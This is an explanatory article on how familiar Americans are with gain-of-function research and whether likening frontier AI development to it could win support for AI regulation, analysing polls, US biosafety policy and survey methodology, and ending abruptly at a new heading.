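# Public awareness of gain-of-function research and its use as a comparison for AI

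## What gain-of-function research is, and why its reputation might matter for AI

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Geneticists use the phrase for a wide range of ordinary laboratory work, but in public debate it nearly always means research that makes a pathogen (an organism that can cause disease) more transmissible or more harmful. The phrase became widely known during the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, when critics claimed that such work at a laboratory in Wuhan, China, might have started the pandemic. Some commentators, including one in the Washington Examiner, now apply it to the development of advanced AI to argue for regulation. Whether this comparison could persuade anyone depends on what the public thinks of a technical phrase that scientists themselves use inconsistently.

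### A broad sense and a narrow one

Scientists gave bacteria the gene for human insulin so that the bacteria could make it, and the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact lists this recombinant insulin among the everyday results of gain-of-function research. Much of the work on pathogens is routine too. One method, serial passaging, needs no gene editing. A researcher infects an animal or a dish of cells, uses the pathogen that grew there to infect the next one, and repeats the process, selecting for the trait of interest each time. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) found this method in about 21 percent of some 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. Their count included loss-of-function research, which weakens a pathogen. The two kinds of work use the same procedures and often occur in the same study, and researchers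 cannot always tell beforehand whether an experiment will make a pathogen more or less dangerous. The aims are often medical. For instance, a laboratory may adapt a flu virus to mice to test an antiviral drug in animals before testing it in people.

Anthony Fauci, who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for 38 years, gave a much narrower definition in 2021. That June, the polling firm Rasmussen Reports quoted him as saying that gain-of-function research means starting with a virus that can already infect people and "making it either more transmissible and/or pathogenic for humans". The mouse-adapted flu virus does not fit this definition, since nobody has made it worse for people.

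In June 2021, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2021) asked whether the government should fund gain-of-function virus research, without defining the term. In May 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) first asked respondents how familiar they were with the phrase, then gave them Fauci's definition and asked whether he had told the truth about government funding. Unlike the 2026 respondents, those in 2021 had to rely on their own understanding of the phrase.

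### How the phrase reached the public

The controversy began in 2011 with alarm over experiments in which two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The papers appeared in 2012. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues write in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (2023) that the papers caused a crisis in the field because they showed that laboratory manipulation could create a new virus with pandemic potential. Defenders of the research replied that health authorities who knew which mutations to fear could watch for them in wild birds. Fauci and two colleagues defended it in a December 2011 Washington Post article titled "A flu virus risk worth taking".

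Gounder notes in *Fauci hearing fact-check* that people only later classed the work Fauci was defending as gain-of-function. ASBMB, the biochemists' society, describes researchers at a National Institutes of Health (NIH) meeting applying what was then a "new term" to high-risk experiments of this type. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with a review framework.

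During the COVID-19 pandemic, Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, argued with Fauci over whether the NIH had funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. At a hearing on 11 May 2021, Paul said it had, and Fauci told him he was "entirely and completely incorrect", as PolitiFact reported. They argued again on 20 July, when Paul cited a paper from the Wuhan work. Fauci said that qualified staff had judged it not to be gain-of-function research, and added, "if anybody is lying here, Senator, it is you" (Fortune, 2021).

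Much of this quarrel was about how to define gain-of-function research. The NIH had for years given grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which used some of the money to work with a Chinese laboratory on bat coronaviruses. According to CityNews' *Anthony Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026), the phrase covers both general research and especially risky experiments, and Fauci has stressed that he meant only the risky ones. A virologist who took his side told Roll Call (2021) that the definition concerns spread and disease in humans, and that tests in a cell line cannot establish either. Republicans preferred the broad definition. In an interview with Fauci's former deputy, released by the House Oversight Committee (2024), the majority's questioner pointed to a definition on the NIH's website, which he took to cover any research that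 gives a biological agent a new attribute. He suggested that what a layperson has in mind falls under it. On the question of funding, then, Paul had a case under the broad definition and Fauci had one under the narrow definition. Neither case settles where the virus came from, though many scientists think it most likely jumped from animals to people and spread at a market in Wuhan.

The phrase became a term of federal policy after Donald Trump returned to office. On 5 May 2025 he signed an order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that directed officials to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also told them to suspend such funding inside the United States until a new policy was ready. The order displaced an earlier set of rules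 one day before they were to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that Trump implied at the signing that such research could have triggered the pandemic.

The order allowed 120 days for the new policy. Officials took more than fourteen months, approving it on 20 July 2026 and releasing it on 28 July. The next day Fauci, by then retired, appeared under subpoena before the Senate committee that Paul chairs. He invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination and refused to answer more than 100 questions, according to Reuters' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026). Gungor (2026) reported in *Anthony Fauci repeatedly invokes Fifth Amendment at contentious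 COVID-19 US Senate hearing* that some of these questions were about gain-of-function research.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

Officials presented the policy as a prohibition. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit one on dangerous gain-of-function research. The adjective "dangerous" matters a great deal here. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a project falls into the forbidden class only if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

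- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The second condition is that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The 2025 order had nearly the same list, but it covered only research that would "seek or achieve" an outcome and mentioned only human populations as hosts, so the class of covered research has grown somewhat since.

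Work that might produce one of these outcomes, without clearly belonging to the forbidden class, goes to review.

| Type of research | Position under the policy |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No federal money |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Federal money possible after an independent body has reviewed the project |
| Research involving countries, institutions or individuals "of concern" | No federal money |
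| Other foreign research that could pose a threat, in countries with inadequate oversight | Federal money possible after a risk assessment |
| Purely computational research | No prohibition, unless an entity of concern takes part |

Work falls into the "potential" category only if experts in the field would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not qualify. Reviewers must make sure that a project stays out of the forbidden class, if necessary by having the researchers change the experiment, and they cannot license dangerous work. Federally funded work in the "potential" category remains suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's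 infectious-disease centre, gives mid-November 2026 as the planned start.

The policy bans only public funding of this research. According to a footnote, stopping all such work, whoever pays for it, would take new legislation. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must report privately funded research of the same type once a year. The government strongly encourages institutions that receive none to adopt equivalent oversight.

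Some headline writers were less careful and left out the word "dangerous," which appears in the text of both The Cancer Letter's *HHS releases government-wide policy to prohibit gain-of-function research* (2026) and VOA's *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*. In the geneticist's sense of the term, those headlines would mean that the government was banning the methods behind recombinant insulin. According to the official release from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the policy preserves the development of vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. Casadevall and colleagues reported in 2023, from a workshop of scientists with opposing views, that the research of real concern makes up a very small fraction of biology.

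It is hard to say how small a fraction of research the policy will affect in practice. In a statement that CIDRAP quoted, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down the research in them would impede the response to future outbreaks. Even some scientists who favor tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now and has long opposed such experiments, rejects the society's complaint and reads the policy as prohibiting work like the bird flu studies. He is an advocate, but the policy's text supports his reading on this point, because making a virus spread between mammals is close to the centre of the definition.

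AI has a minor role in the policy. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose this over banning funding for biological research that uses AI. The concern is that AI might help somebody design a pathogen. The policy does not treat building an AI system as gain-of-function research.

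### The case for borrowing the name

The gain-of-function comparison goes further. It is the claim, made to persuade, that developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) is itself a kind of gain-of-function research. The resemblance is easy enough to see: developers deliberately give a system stronger abilities, and they cannot fully predict which abilities it will end up with. The hope is that listeners who already condemn the virus work will extend the judgement to AI. For this to produce new support for AI regulation, five premises have to hold:

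1. Enough people know the phrase.
2. Those who know it want the research stopped.
3. Their hostility is broad, crossing party lines, and lasting.
4. The hostility transfers to AI when somebody gives AI the name.
5. The comparison reaches people who do not already favor AI regulation.

The comparison has a special advantage only where the phrase "gain-of-function research" already has a reputation. An advocate could explain the research in a sentence to people who don't recognize the phrase, but any persuasion would then come from the explanation, and the advocate could have used that sentence to explain the risks of AI instead.

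People can also know the phrase without condemning the research, as a microbiologist might. "Stopped" can mean anything from a pause in public grants to a full ban. This ambiguity complicates the comparison with AI, because private companies pay for most frontier AI development. A voter could oppose taxpayer funding for virus laboratories without wanting to restrict what companies do with their own money.

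It's unclear how widespread or lasting the hostility to gain-of-function research is, because people learned the phrase from a fight between a Republican senator and Anthony Fauci, whom many conservatives already disliked. Some of the hostility may therefore be directed at Fauci, China, or pandemic policy generally, and it's not obvious that any of that would extend to an AI company. It could also fade as those disputes fade.

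Polls about viruses provide the least evidence about the premise that the reputation of gain-of-function research would transfer to AI. Such a transfer would be a framing effect, a change in opinion caused by how an issue is described while the facts stay the same. Someone can think gain-of-function research is reckless and still reply that software is not a virus. To find out how many people would reply that way, a researcher would have to describe AI to two random groups, using the label "gain-of-function" with only one of them, and compare their answers.

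Even if the comparison transfers gain-of-function research's bad reputation to AI, measured support for regulating AI might hardly change, because most people who dislike the research may already want AI regulated. Survey researchers call this limit a ceiling effect.

### Reading the polls

Polls supply most of the evidence on the first three premises, and a few technical points affect how far to trust them.

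Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from questioning some people instead of everybody. Rasmussen Reports (2026) surveyed 1,060 people in May 2026 and gave a margin of 3 percentage points at a 95 percent confidence level. This means that if the firm repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95 in every 100 results would be within 3 points of the true figure for the population it sampled. For an answer near 50 percent, the standard calculation is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,060), or 0.03. The margin is larger for smaller groups, at about 5 points for a third of that sample, such as the supporters of one party. It is also larger for comparisons between polls. The share of voters saying that Fauci had not told the truth about funding was 46 percent in the firm's June 2021 survey and 43 percent in May 2026, but the margin on a difference between two samples of this size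 is a little over 4 points, so chance alone could explain the fall. The margin also does not cover any other source of error, such as a leading question or a sample that was not random.

Rasmussen surveyed likely voters, the people a pollster expects to vote, usually based on their voting record or stated plans. They tend to be older than the adult population and to follow politics more closely. Presumably more of them have heard of a phrase that senators argue about, so a figure for likely voters probably overstates recognition among all adults.

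A forced choice is a question without a "not sure" option. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026), 36 percent of respondents answered yes to a question about Fauci's truthfulness, 43 percent answered no and 21 percent were not sure. If the firm had offered only yes and no, and the unsure respondents had split evenly, "no" would have reached 53.5 percent, and a headline could have reported a majority without any change in opinion.

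Some of those extra answers would have been non-attitudes, which are answers people make up on the spot. Respondents do this out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, most often when the subject is obscure, and the results don't distinguish these answers from firm convictions. Defining the subject in the question helps such people answer, but a respondent who has just read that scientists make viruses more transmissible, and dislikes the idea, is reacting to the description, while the gain-of-function comparison relies on opinions people held before they were polled.

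## How many people recognize the phrase

In May 2026, 38 percent of likely US voters told Rasmussen Reports that they were very or somewhat familiar with gain-of-function virus research. This is the most direct figure on recognition of the phrase, but it is probably too high. Nobody tested whether these respondents could say what the research is.

The firm opened its survey of 10–12 May with the question "How familiar are you with 'gain of function' virus research?" Fifteen percent said they were very familiar with it, 23 percent somewhat, 26 percent not very and 29 percent not at all, while 8 percent were not sure. Respondents had not yet seen Fauci's definition, though anyone new to the phrase could get a rough idea of the subject from the word "virus".

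Rasmussen Reports combined the "not very" and "not at all" answers and reported that 55 percent of voters were not familiar with the research. That's fair if "familiar" means able to follow a conversation about it. But some people who answered "not very familiar" have presumably heard the phrase on the news and couldn't explain it. If all of them have heard it, 64 percent of voters would at least recognize the phrase.

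Recognizing the phrase without understanding it still matters for the AI comparison, because people can dislike the name of a laboratory method they don't understand. But people who only dimly remember the phrase probably feel less strongly about it than those who followed the dispute, so they have less of an opinion to carry over to AI.

### Who claims to know it

Familiarity differs more by politics than by age or schooling. The table gives the results for the main groups in Rasmussen Reports' *Crosstabs* (2026).

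| Group | Very familiar | Somewhat familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 15% | 23% | 38% |
| Republicans | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| Democrats | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Unaffiliated | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| Conservatives | 24% | 30% | 54% |
| Moderates | 11% | 18% | 29% |
| Liberals | 7% | 19% | 26% |
| Aged 18–29 | 10% | 22% | 32% |
| Aged 30–39 | 15% | 21% | 36% |
| Aged 40–49 | 10% | 23% | 33% |
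| Aged 50–64 | 19% | 19% | 38% |
| Aged 65 and over | 15% | 29% | 44% |
| High school graduates | 10% | 21% | 31% |
| Some college | 15% | 18% | 33% |
| College graduates | 14% | 24% | 38% |
| Graduate school | 20% | 27% | 47% |

The 20-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is too large for chance to explain. Each party made up about a third of the sample, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups of that size is about 7 points. Nearly all of the gap comes from people who said they were "somewhat familiar" with the phrase. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say they were very familiar with it, but 24 percent of conservatives gave that answer, compared with 7 percent of liberals. The widest gap was between supporters and opponents of President Donald Trump. Among voters who strongly approve of him, 65 percent claimed some familiarity, compared with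 26 percent of those who strongly disapprove.

One would expect this pattern if people learned the phrase from a Republican campaign against Fauci. An advocate who compares AI to gain-of-function research could assume that about half of conservatives have some familiarity with the phrase, but would have to explain it to about three in four liberals.

The differences by age and education deserve less weight. Familiarity doesn't rise steadily with age, and the poll reached only about 320 people under 40, so the 12-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups could be mostly noise. Familiarity rises more steadily with education from high school graduates upward, but 55 percent of voters who attended high school without graduating claimed familiarity, a higher share than among people who had been to graduate school. Few likely voters lack a diploma, so this group must be small, and results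 from a few dozen people can vary widely by chance. Some of these respondents may also have claimed knowledge they didn't have. Men (44 percent) claimed familiarity more often than women (31 percent).

### How far to trust the pollster

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from Rasmussen Reports, a polling firm with a disputed reputation. It pays for its own polls and earns its money from subscriptions, sponsorships and advertising. Pulse Opinion Research conducts the interviews. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Methodology*, a recorded voice reads the questions to people at randomly selected phone numbers, and an online panel represents those who have given up landlines. The firm then weights the answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population in age, race, sex and party. No census records party, so the firm sets the party targets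 itself, using voting history, national trends and recent polls.

The firm's election record is mixed, with a lean towards Republicans. After the 2010 midterms, the statistician Nate Silver calculated in the New York Times that its final state polls had overestimated Republican candidates by nearly 4 points on average. It did well in 2016, when it had Hillary Clinton 2 points ahead nationally, about her margin in the popular vote. In March 2024 the polling site FiveThirtyEight dropped the firm from its averages and forecasts for failing to meet the site's standards.

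Rasmussen Reports has answered its critics by saying that it called 33 of 36 Senate races correctly in 2014, and that its question on the House vote correctly predicted the split result of 2018, when Democrats won the House and Republicans kept the Senate. Neither claim is very reassuring. Most Senate races are lopsided enough that any competent pollster will name the winner, and the firm's last poll before the 2018 election had Republicans a point ahead in the national House vote, which Democrats won by more than 8 points.

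A Republican lean would distort the familiarity figure only slightly if the only problem is that the sample has too many Republicans. The May sample was 35 percent Democratic, 33 percent Republican and 32 percent unaffiliated. Familiarity was 20 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, so if the true electorate had 5 points fewer Republicans and 5 points more Democrats, the total would fall by 0.05 × 20, or 1 point. The survey also asked about a cover-up of China's role in the pandemic and about deaths from vaccines, but only after the familiarity question, so those questions could not have influenced the answers to it.

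The more serious worry is that people who answer recorded questions about politics are probably more interested in politics than the average voter, and weighting by age and party doesn't correct for that. The online panel has a similar problem, since people choose to join it. Both biases would raise reported familiarity.

### Why the 2021 figure does not show a decline

Rasmussen Reports' *Only 40% of Voters Think Dr. Fauci Told the Truth About Virus* (2021) reports that 61 percent of likely voters surveyed on 6–7 June 2021 said they had followed recent news about the research at least somewhat closely, and 39 percent said very closely. In the firm's 2026 survey, 38 percent claimed familiarity and 15 percent claimed a lot of it. The difference might suggest that the public has largely forgotten the phrase.

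The two questions measure different things, though. In 2021 Rasmussen Reports asked how closely people had followed "recent news reports about U.S. government funding" for the research. A voter who had watched Rand Paul and Fauci argue could truthfully answer "very closely" without being able to explain what the research involves. A virologist who ignores politics would be very familiar with the research but might have followed none of the news.

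The timing also favoured a high figure. The firm asked its question less than four weeks after the hearing of 11 May 2021, when the origin of the pandemic was in the headlines. People also tend to say they follow the news, partly because it sounds responsible. Someone who had seen a few stories about Fauci might well have picked "somewhat closely", whereas "somewhat familiar" implies remembering something from them.

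Measuring a trend would require asking similar samples the same question. Rasmussen Reports repeated the 2021 question word for word that October but did not use it in May 2026, and it had not asked the familiarity question in June 2021. Recognition of the phrase could therefore have fallen, risen or barely changed.

A fall is plausible, since awareness of other science-policy stories has faded quickly. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Public Concern about Threats to Public Health and Science Remains Modest* gives results from a survey question, asked twice in 2025, about whether people had heard anything since January about various federal actions. In March, 70.2 percent said they had heard about the termination of research grants, but in September only 54.7 percent did. Anyone who had heard the news by March had still heard it by September, so presumably some people had forgotten it or no longer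 thought of what they had heard as an answer to the question. In September, between 15 and 20 percent couldn't say whether they had heard about a given action.

Awareness of a current story can drop 15 points in six months, so some people who knew the phrase in 2021 had probably forgotten it by 2026. But the phrase kept returning to the news, with Trump's order in 2025 and the continuing pursuit of Fauci, which may have reminded people of it.

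### Claiming to know things

Both Rasmussen questions rely on self-report, and people claim to know things they don't, which psychologists call overclaiming. The clearest way to detect it is to ask people about something that does not exist.

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published a classic study in which they asked local residents whether the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Some respondents probably assumed from the question that the act was real and answered based on a guess about what it contained.

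Bishop's team measured non-attitudes. In a 2015 article in Psychological Science, the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied claims of knowledge. They asked people to rate how well they knew a list of terms, most of them real and a few invented, including the biological-sounding "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". Participants who thought they knew a lot about biology claimed more knowledge of the invented biology terms, even after a warning that some terms on the list were fake. In another experiment, people who had just taken an easy geography quiz, which made them feel they were good at geography, were more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist.

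"Gain of function" invites the same mistake. It consists of ordinary words, it sounds like something one ought to have read about, and the question attached it to viruses just a few years after a pandemic. Some of the 38 percent were almost certainly guessing. A pollster could estimate how many by adding an invented term to the survey. If a share *f* of the people who don't know the real phrase claim to know it anyway, and everyone who does know it says so, then the observed share is

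observed = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *f*

where *k* is the share who really know it. Solving for *k* gives (observed − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*). With 38 percent observed and a false-claim rate of 10 percent, real familiarity would be about 31 percent. At a rate of 20 percent it would be 22 or 23 percent. These rates are only illustrations, since the firm did not include an invented term.

Overclaiming could also distort the differences between groups. If confidence drives overclaiming, as Atir and her co-authors found, voters who feel well informed about the pandemic would overclaim the most. Part of the gap between conservatives and liberals might therefore reflect a difference in confidence. Confidence probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since conservative politicians and media have paid much more attention to the subject.

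Some people also understate their familiarity. A careful person who has read several articles may still answer "not very familiar" because they have noticed how much the experts disagree. But this is probably rarer than bluffing, so correcting for both would most likely leave the figure below 38 percent.

In the May survey, 65 percent of those who said they were not at all familiar with the research still gave a definite yes or no when asked whether Fauci had told the truth about its funding, according to crosstabs from Rasmussen Reports. They had read a one-sentence definition by then, and many already had views about Fauci, but neither meant they knew anything about the funding.

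### All adults, and people outside the United States

The surveys with broader samples did not ask about familiarity, so any figure for all adults is a guess, presumably below the 38 percent found among likely voters. In the crosstabs of the likely-voter survey, 13 percent of respondents who did not vote in 2024 claimed to be somewhat familiar with the research, and none claimed to be very familiar. This group is surely tiny, because a screen for likely voters removes most such people. If the 13 percent figure still held for non-voters generally, and they make up a third of adults, familiarity among all adults would be about 30 percent (two-thirds of 38 plus a third of 13), before any correction for overclaiming.

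The nearest thing to a national poll of adults on the subject is YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025), for which the firm questioned 1,140 adult citizens on 7–9 May 2025, just after Trump signed his order. It asked whether they would support or oppose restricting gain-of-function research, described as work on pathogens and toxins "that could increase their harmfulness". The share who said they were not sure was 22 percent, about the same as for ending government-run moon missions (23 percent), a subject that needs no technical vocabulary. The other 78 percent cannot all have known the phrase, since a year later barely half that share of a more attentive group claimed even some familiarity with it. Many must have been reacting to the description, or to the other proposals on the list, most of which came from the Trump administration.

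People more readily admit that they don't know something when a survey offers that as an answer. When KFF, a health policy research organization, asked adults whether mRNA vaccines are safe, 52 percent chose the option that they didn't know enough to say. Most Americans have had at least one dose of an mRNA vaccine, and the technology had been a political issue for years. If half of adults feel unable to judge something this familiar, it would be surprising if a majority had a settled understanding of gain-of-function research.

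No pollster seems to have tested whether people know what the phrase means. A pollster could do so cheaply by offering four possible definitions and a "don't know" option, then counting the right answers. It would be harder to decide which answer is right, since a geneticist might choose the broad definition and a senator's supporter the narrow one. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist known for arguing that the virus might have come from a laboratory, asked Twitter users a question about the phrase in June 2021. Her respondents had chosen to follow her and to answer, so the replies show how an unusually interested audience understood the phrase and can't be used to estimate the public's understanding.

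All of these figures are for the United States. Recognition is probably lower in other countries, where the dispute between Paul and Fauci was foreign news and there has been no comparable fight over funding local laboratories to make the phrase familiar. However, no poll outside the United States seems to have measured this.

### After the summer of 2026

The May survey also predates the new federal policy and Fauci's appearance before the Senate, both in late July 2026. Pollsters surveyed the public again in August, but they asked about Fauci rather than the research. In Rasmussen Reports' *46% Want Contempt Charges Against Dr. Fauci*, only 13 percent of likely voters had no view on whether he should be prosecuted for refusing to answer the committee's questions. In Angus Reid Institute's *Americans more likely to trust Fauci than RFK Jr* (2026), 43 percent of Americans called the criticism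 of him fair and 36 percent unfair, so nearly four in five took a side. Even allowing for people who answer without thinking, Fauci is evidently much better known than gain-of-function research.

The hearing, or the coverage around it, seems to have reached a wide audience. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,904 adults on 4–17 August. Half were confident that Fauci had given the public trustworthy health information, down from 55 percent in April, after more than a year without significant change. Unlike Rasmussen's polls, this one used a probability sample, in which people are invited at random and cannot volunteer. Some people might also have learned the phrase from the news, but they might equally have learned only that a retired official refused to answer questions. Repeating the May question would help to show which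 happened, but no pollster appears to have done so.

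## How many people want the research stopped

In three national polls, two from June 2021 and one from May 2025, about a third of Americans wanted gain-of-function research stopped, restricted or cut off from government money. The share on the other side varied much more, from 34 to 67 percent, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

People can object to the research in at least four ways, which headlines about these polls tend to conflate. Some want a full ban, which would make the research illegal no matter who pays for it. Others want to end only public funding, which is roughly what the federal policy of July 2026 does for the most dangerous work. A third group would let the government keep funding the research under stricter oversight. A fourth mainly objects to sending American money to laboratories in China, and might not mind the same experiment in the United States.

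Anyone who wants a full ban presumably also wants a funding ban, and anyone who wants a funding ban wants no money to go to Wuhan. Support should therefore be higher for the milder measures.

### Two polls in June 2021

On 6–7 June 2021, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters whether the US government should fund gain-of-function virus research. Thirty-four percent said yes, 31 percent said no and 35 percent were not sure. The previous question was about news coverage of "so-called" gain-of-function research, and that wording might have made a few people suspicious. Neither question explained what the research involves or what it is for, so "not sure" was a sensible answer for anyone who hadn't followed the dispute.

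Three weeks later, on 29–30 June, the news outlet The Hill and the polling firm HarrisX asked 950 registered voters online a very different question, which made them choose between two positions. Schulte reported in *Poll* that 67 percent wanted medical researchers to keep working with viruses in the search for cures, despite the risk of creating deadlier mutations. The other 33 percent said this type of research should stop, even if vaccines and cures might then take longer.

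The table compares the two polls. For the parties, the "not sure" and "stop" figures are 100 minus the published answers.

| Group | Fund it (Rasmussen Reports) | Don't fund it | Not sure | Continue it (Hill-HarrisX) | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 34% | 31% | 35% | 67% | 33% |
| Democrats | 52% | 16% | 32% | 77% | 23% |
| Unaffiliated or independent | 24% | 36% | 40% | 66% | 34% |
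| Republicans | 24% | 44% | 32% | 58% | 42% |

Opposition was almost the same in both polls, although the headlines suggested that voters were evenly divided in early June and favored the research two to one by the end of the month. The 2-point difference in opposition is well within sampling error, which is about 4 points for a comparison between samples of this size. The opposition figures for each party also roughly match. If each party made up about a third of each sample, the margin of error for a difference between the polls is about 8 points, and none of these figures differs by more than 7.

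### Where the unsure voters went

Support for the research was 33 points higher in the second poll than in the early June one, while opposition was only 2 points higher. The obvious explanation is that voters who were unsure in early June supported the research once HarrisX made them choose and told them it might lead to cures. If nobody with a view had changed sides, about 94 percent of the unsure voters would have had to choose "continue".

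That's a lopsided split, and the party figures make it harder to believe. The explanation fits the Democratic figures, since the 32 percent who were unsure could have divided 25 to 7 in favor of continuing. But Republican support was 34 points higher in the second poll, and only 32 percent of Republicans had been unsure. Even if all of them chose "continue", a few of those who opposed funding must have done so too, unless the two-point difference is noise. It would also be odd if the only unsure voters who ended up against the research were Democrats.

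A more plausible account is that voters moved in both directions. Some of the unsure chose "stop", and a similar number of people who had opposed government funding chose "continue", perhaps because HarrisX didn't ask them to pay for anything. Suppose that everyone who favored funding also wanted the research to continue. Let *s* be the share of funding opponents who would let it continue, and *u* the share of unsure voters who would stop it. To match the second poll, these shares have to satisfy

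31 × (1 − *s*) + 35 × *u* = 33

If none of the funding opponents switched (*s* = 0), about 6 percent of the unsure would have chosen "stop" (*u*), which is the lopsided split above. If a fifth switched, 23 percent of the unsure would have chosen "stop". If half switched, the unsure would have divided evenly.

The two polls can't show which of these happened, because HarrisX and Rasmussen Reports questioned different people. The third of voters who objected in one poll may not be the same third who objected in the other. If half of the funding opponents would have let the research continue, only about 16 percent of voters would have opposed it under both questions. An advocate who relies on existing opposition to the research would want to know how large this group is, because its members would object under both wordings.

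### The pull of cures

The wording of the HarrisX question favored the research. Both options mentioned cures, one as the aim of the work and the other as something that stopping it would delay. The risk appeared only once, as something that "might" happen during the work. But in the experiments that critics worry about most, researchers often intend, or at least expect, to make a more dangerous virus. HarrisX also asked the question in the middle of a vaccination campaign, when most people already knew that virus research could produce vaccines.

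Large majorities of Americans support medical research when a pollster describes it by its benefits. AACR's *Voters’ Attitudes About Federal Funding for Cancer Research* (2025) reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters from August 2025. Pollsters told respondents that public money pays for research on treating, preventing and curing major diseases, then asked whether they favored using taxpayer dollars for it. Ninety-four percent of Democrats and 86 percent of Republicans did, as did 88 percent of those for whom cutting federal debt and spending was a high priority. AACR is a cancer-research association that wants this funding to continue, and the wording encouraged support, but a more neutral question would surely still have found a large majority in favor.

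The word "medical" may raise support for research by itself. In a survey listed among the publications of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, 57 percent of Americans favored more funding for medical research and 42 percent favored more for scientific research. Among Republicans, the figures were 48 and 31 percent. The survey drew 31,062 responses between April and June 2025, according to Rutgers' *Americans Largely Disapprove of Attacks on Science and Medicine, Survey Finds*, so sampling error can't account for the 15-point gap. Part of the gap could reflect a real difference in preferences, because "scientific research" also covers telescopes and particle physics, which some people might reasonably value less than medicine. Still, a question about "medical research" on viruses would tend to draw more support than one about "gain-of-function virus research", even if both describe the same laboratory.

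The HarrisX result still has some value, because defenders of the research do argue that it helps to produce vaccines and prepare for outbreaks, and voters would hear that argument in any real campaign to stop the research. The result is best read as an estimate of opinion after people have heard a good case for the research and a brief, mild case against it.

### What happens when people hear about the risks

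A survey from 2017, before the pandemic, suggests the opposite. In *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research*, MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues (2020) surveyed 274 people in Australia and 278 in the United States about "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that aims to help people but could harm them through an accident or deliberate misuse. Their main example was gain-of-function work on influenza. They excluded people working as medical researchers, infectious-disease researchers or law enforcement professionals.

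Respondents to an online survey answered the same questions several times, reading background information and case studies in between. At the start, only 23 percent had heard of gain-of-function research. When asked whether it was acceptable, 36 percent said yes, 28 percent said no and 36 percent were unsure. By the end, the share who found it unacceptable had risen to 44 percent.

MacIntyre and colleagues reported enough detail to work out most of the changes in people's answers. The paper gives some of the numbers below, and the rest follow by subtraction.

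| Answer at the start | People | Acceptable at the end | Unsure at the end | Unacceptable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 200 | 127 | 37 | 36 |
| Unsure | 198 | 19 | 106 | 73 |
| Unacceptable | 154 | 20 in these two columns together | | 134 |
| Total | 552 | 146 to 166 | 143 to 163 | 243 |

Support fell from 36 percent to between 26 and 30 percent. After MacIntyre's team told people about accidents, bioterrorism and the storage of dangerous viruses, 73 of the 92 unsure people who made up their minds decided against the research. Unsure people apparently moved towards support when HarrisX told them about cures, so their decision seems to depend on what they are told.

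The researchers described their material as factual and non-partisan but acknowledged that the survey's framing could have biased the answers. Accurate material can still be mostly alarming, and a series of questions about laboratory accidents is likely to make people think about them. No comparison group answered the questions twice without reading the material, so some of the change might have happened anyway. The sample was small, and half of it was Australian.

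Two-thirds of respondents gave the same answer at the end of the survey as at the start, and more than half of those who started unsure were still unsure. These 106 people had read several pages on the subject without taking a side, which a forced-choice question would have hidden.

The answers at the start of the 2017 survey (36 percent for, 28 percent against and 36 percent unsure) are very close to Rasmussen's in June 2021 (34, 31 and 35 percent). The questions and populations differ too much for the similarity to mean much, but opposition to the research may have been at about this level before most people had any reason to connect it with COVID-19.

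### Does knowing more make people hostile?

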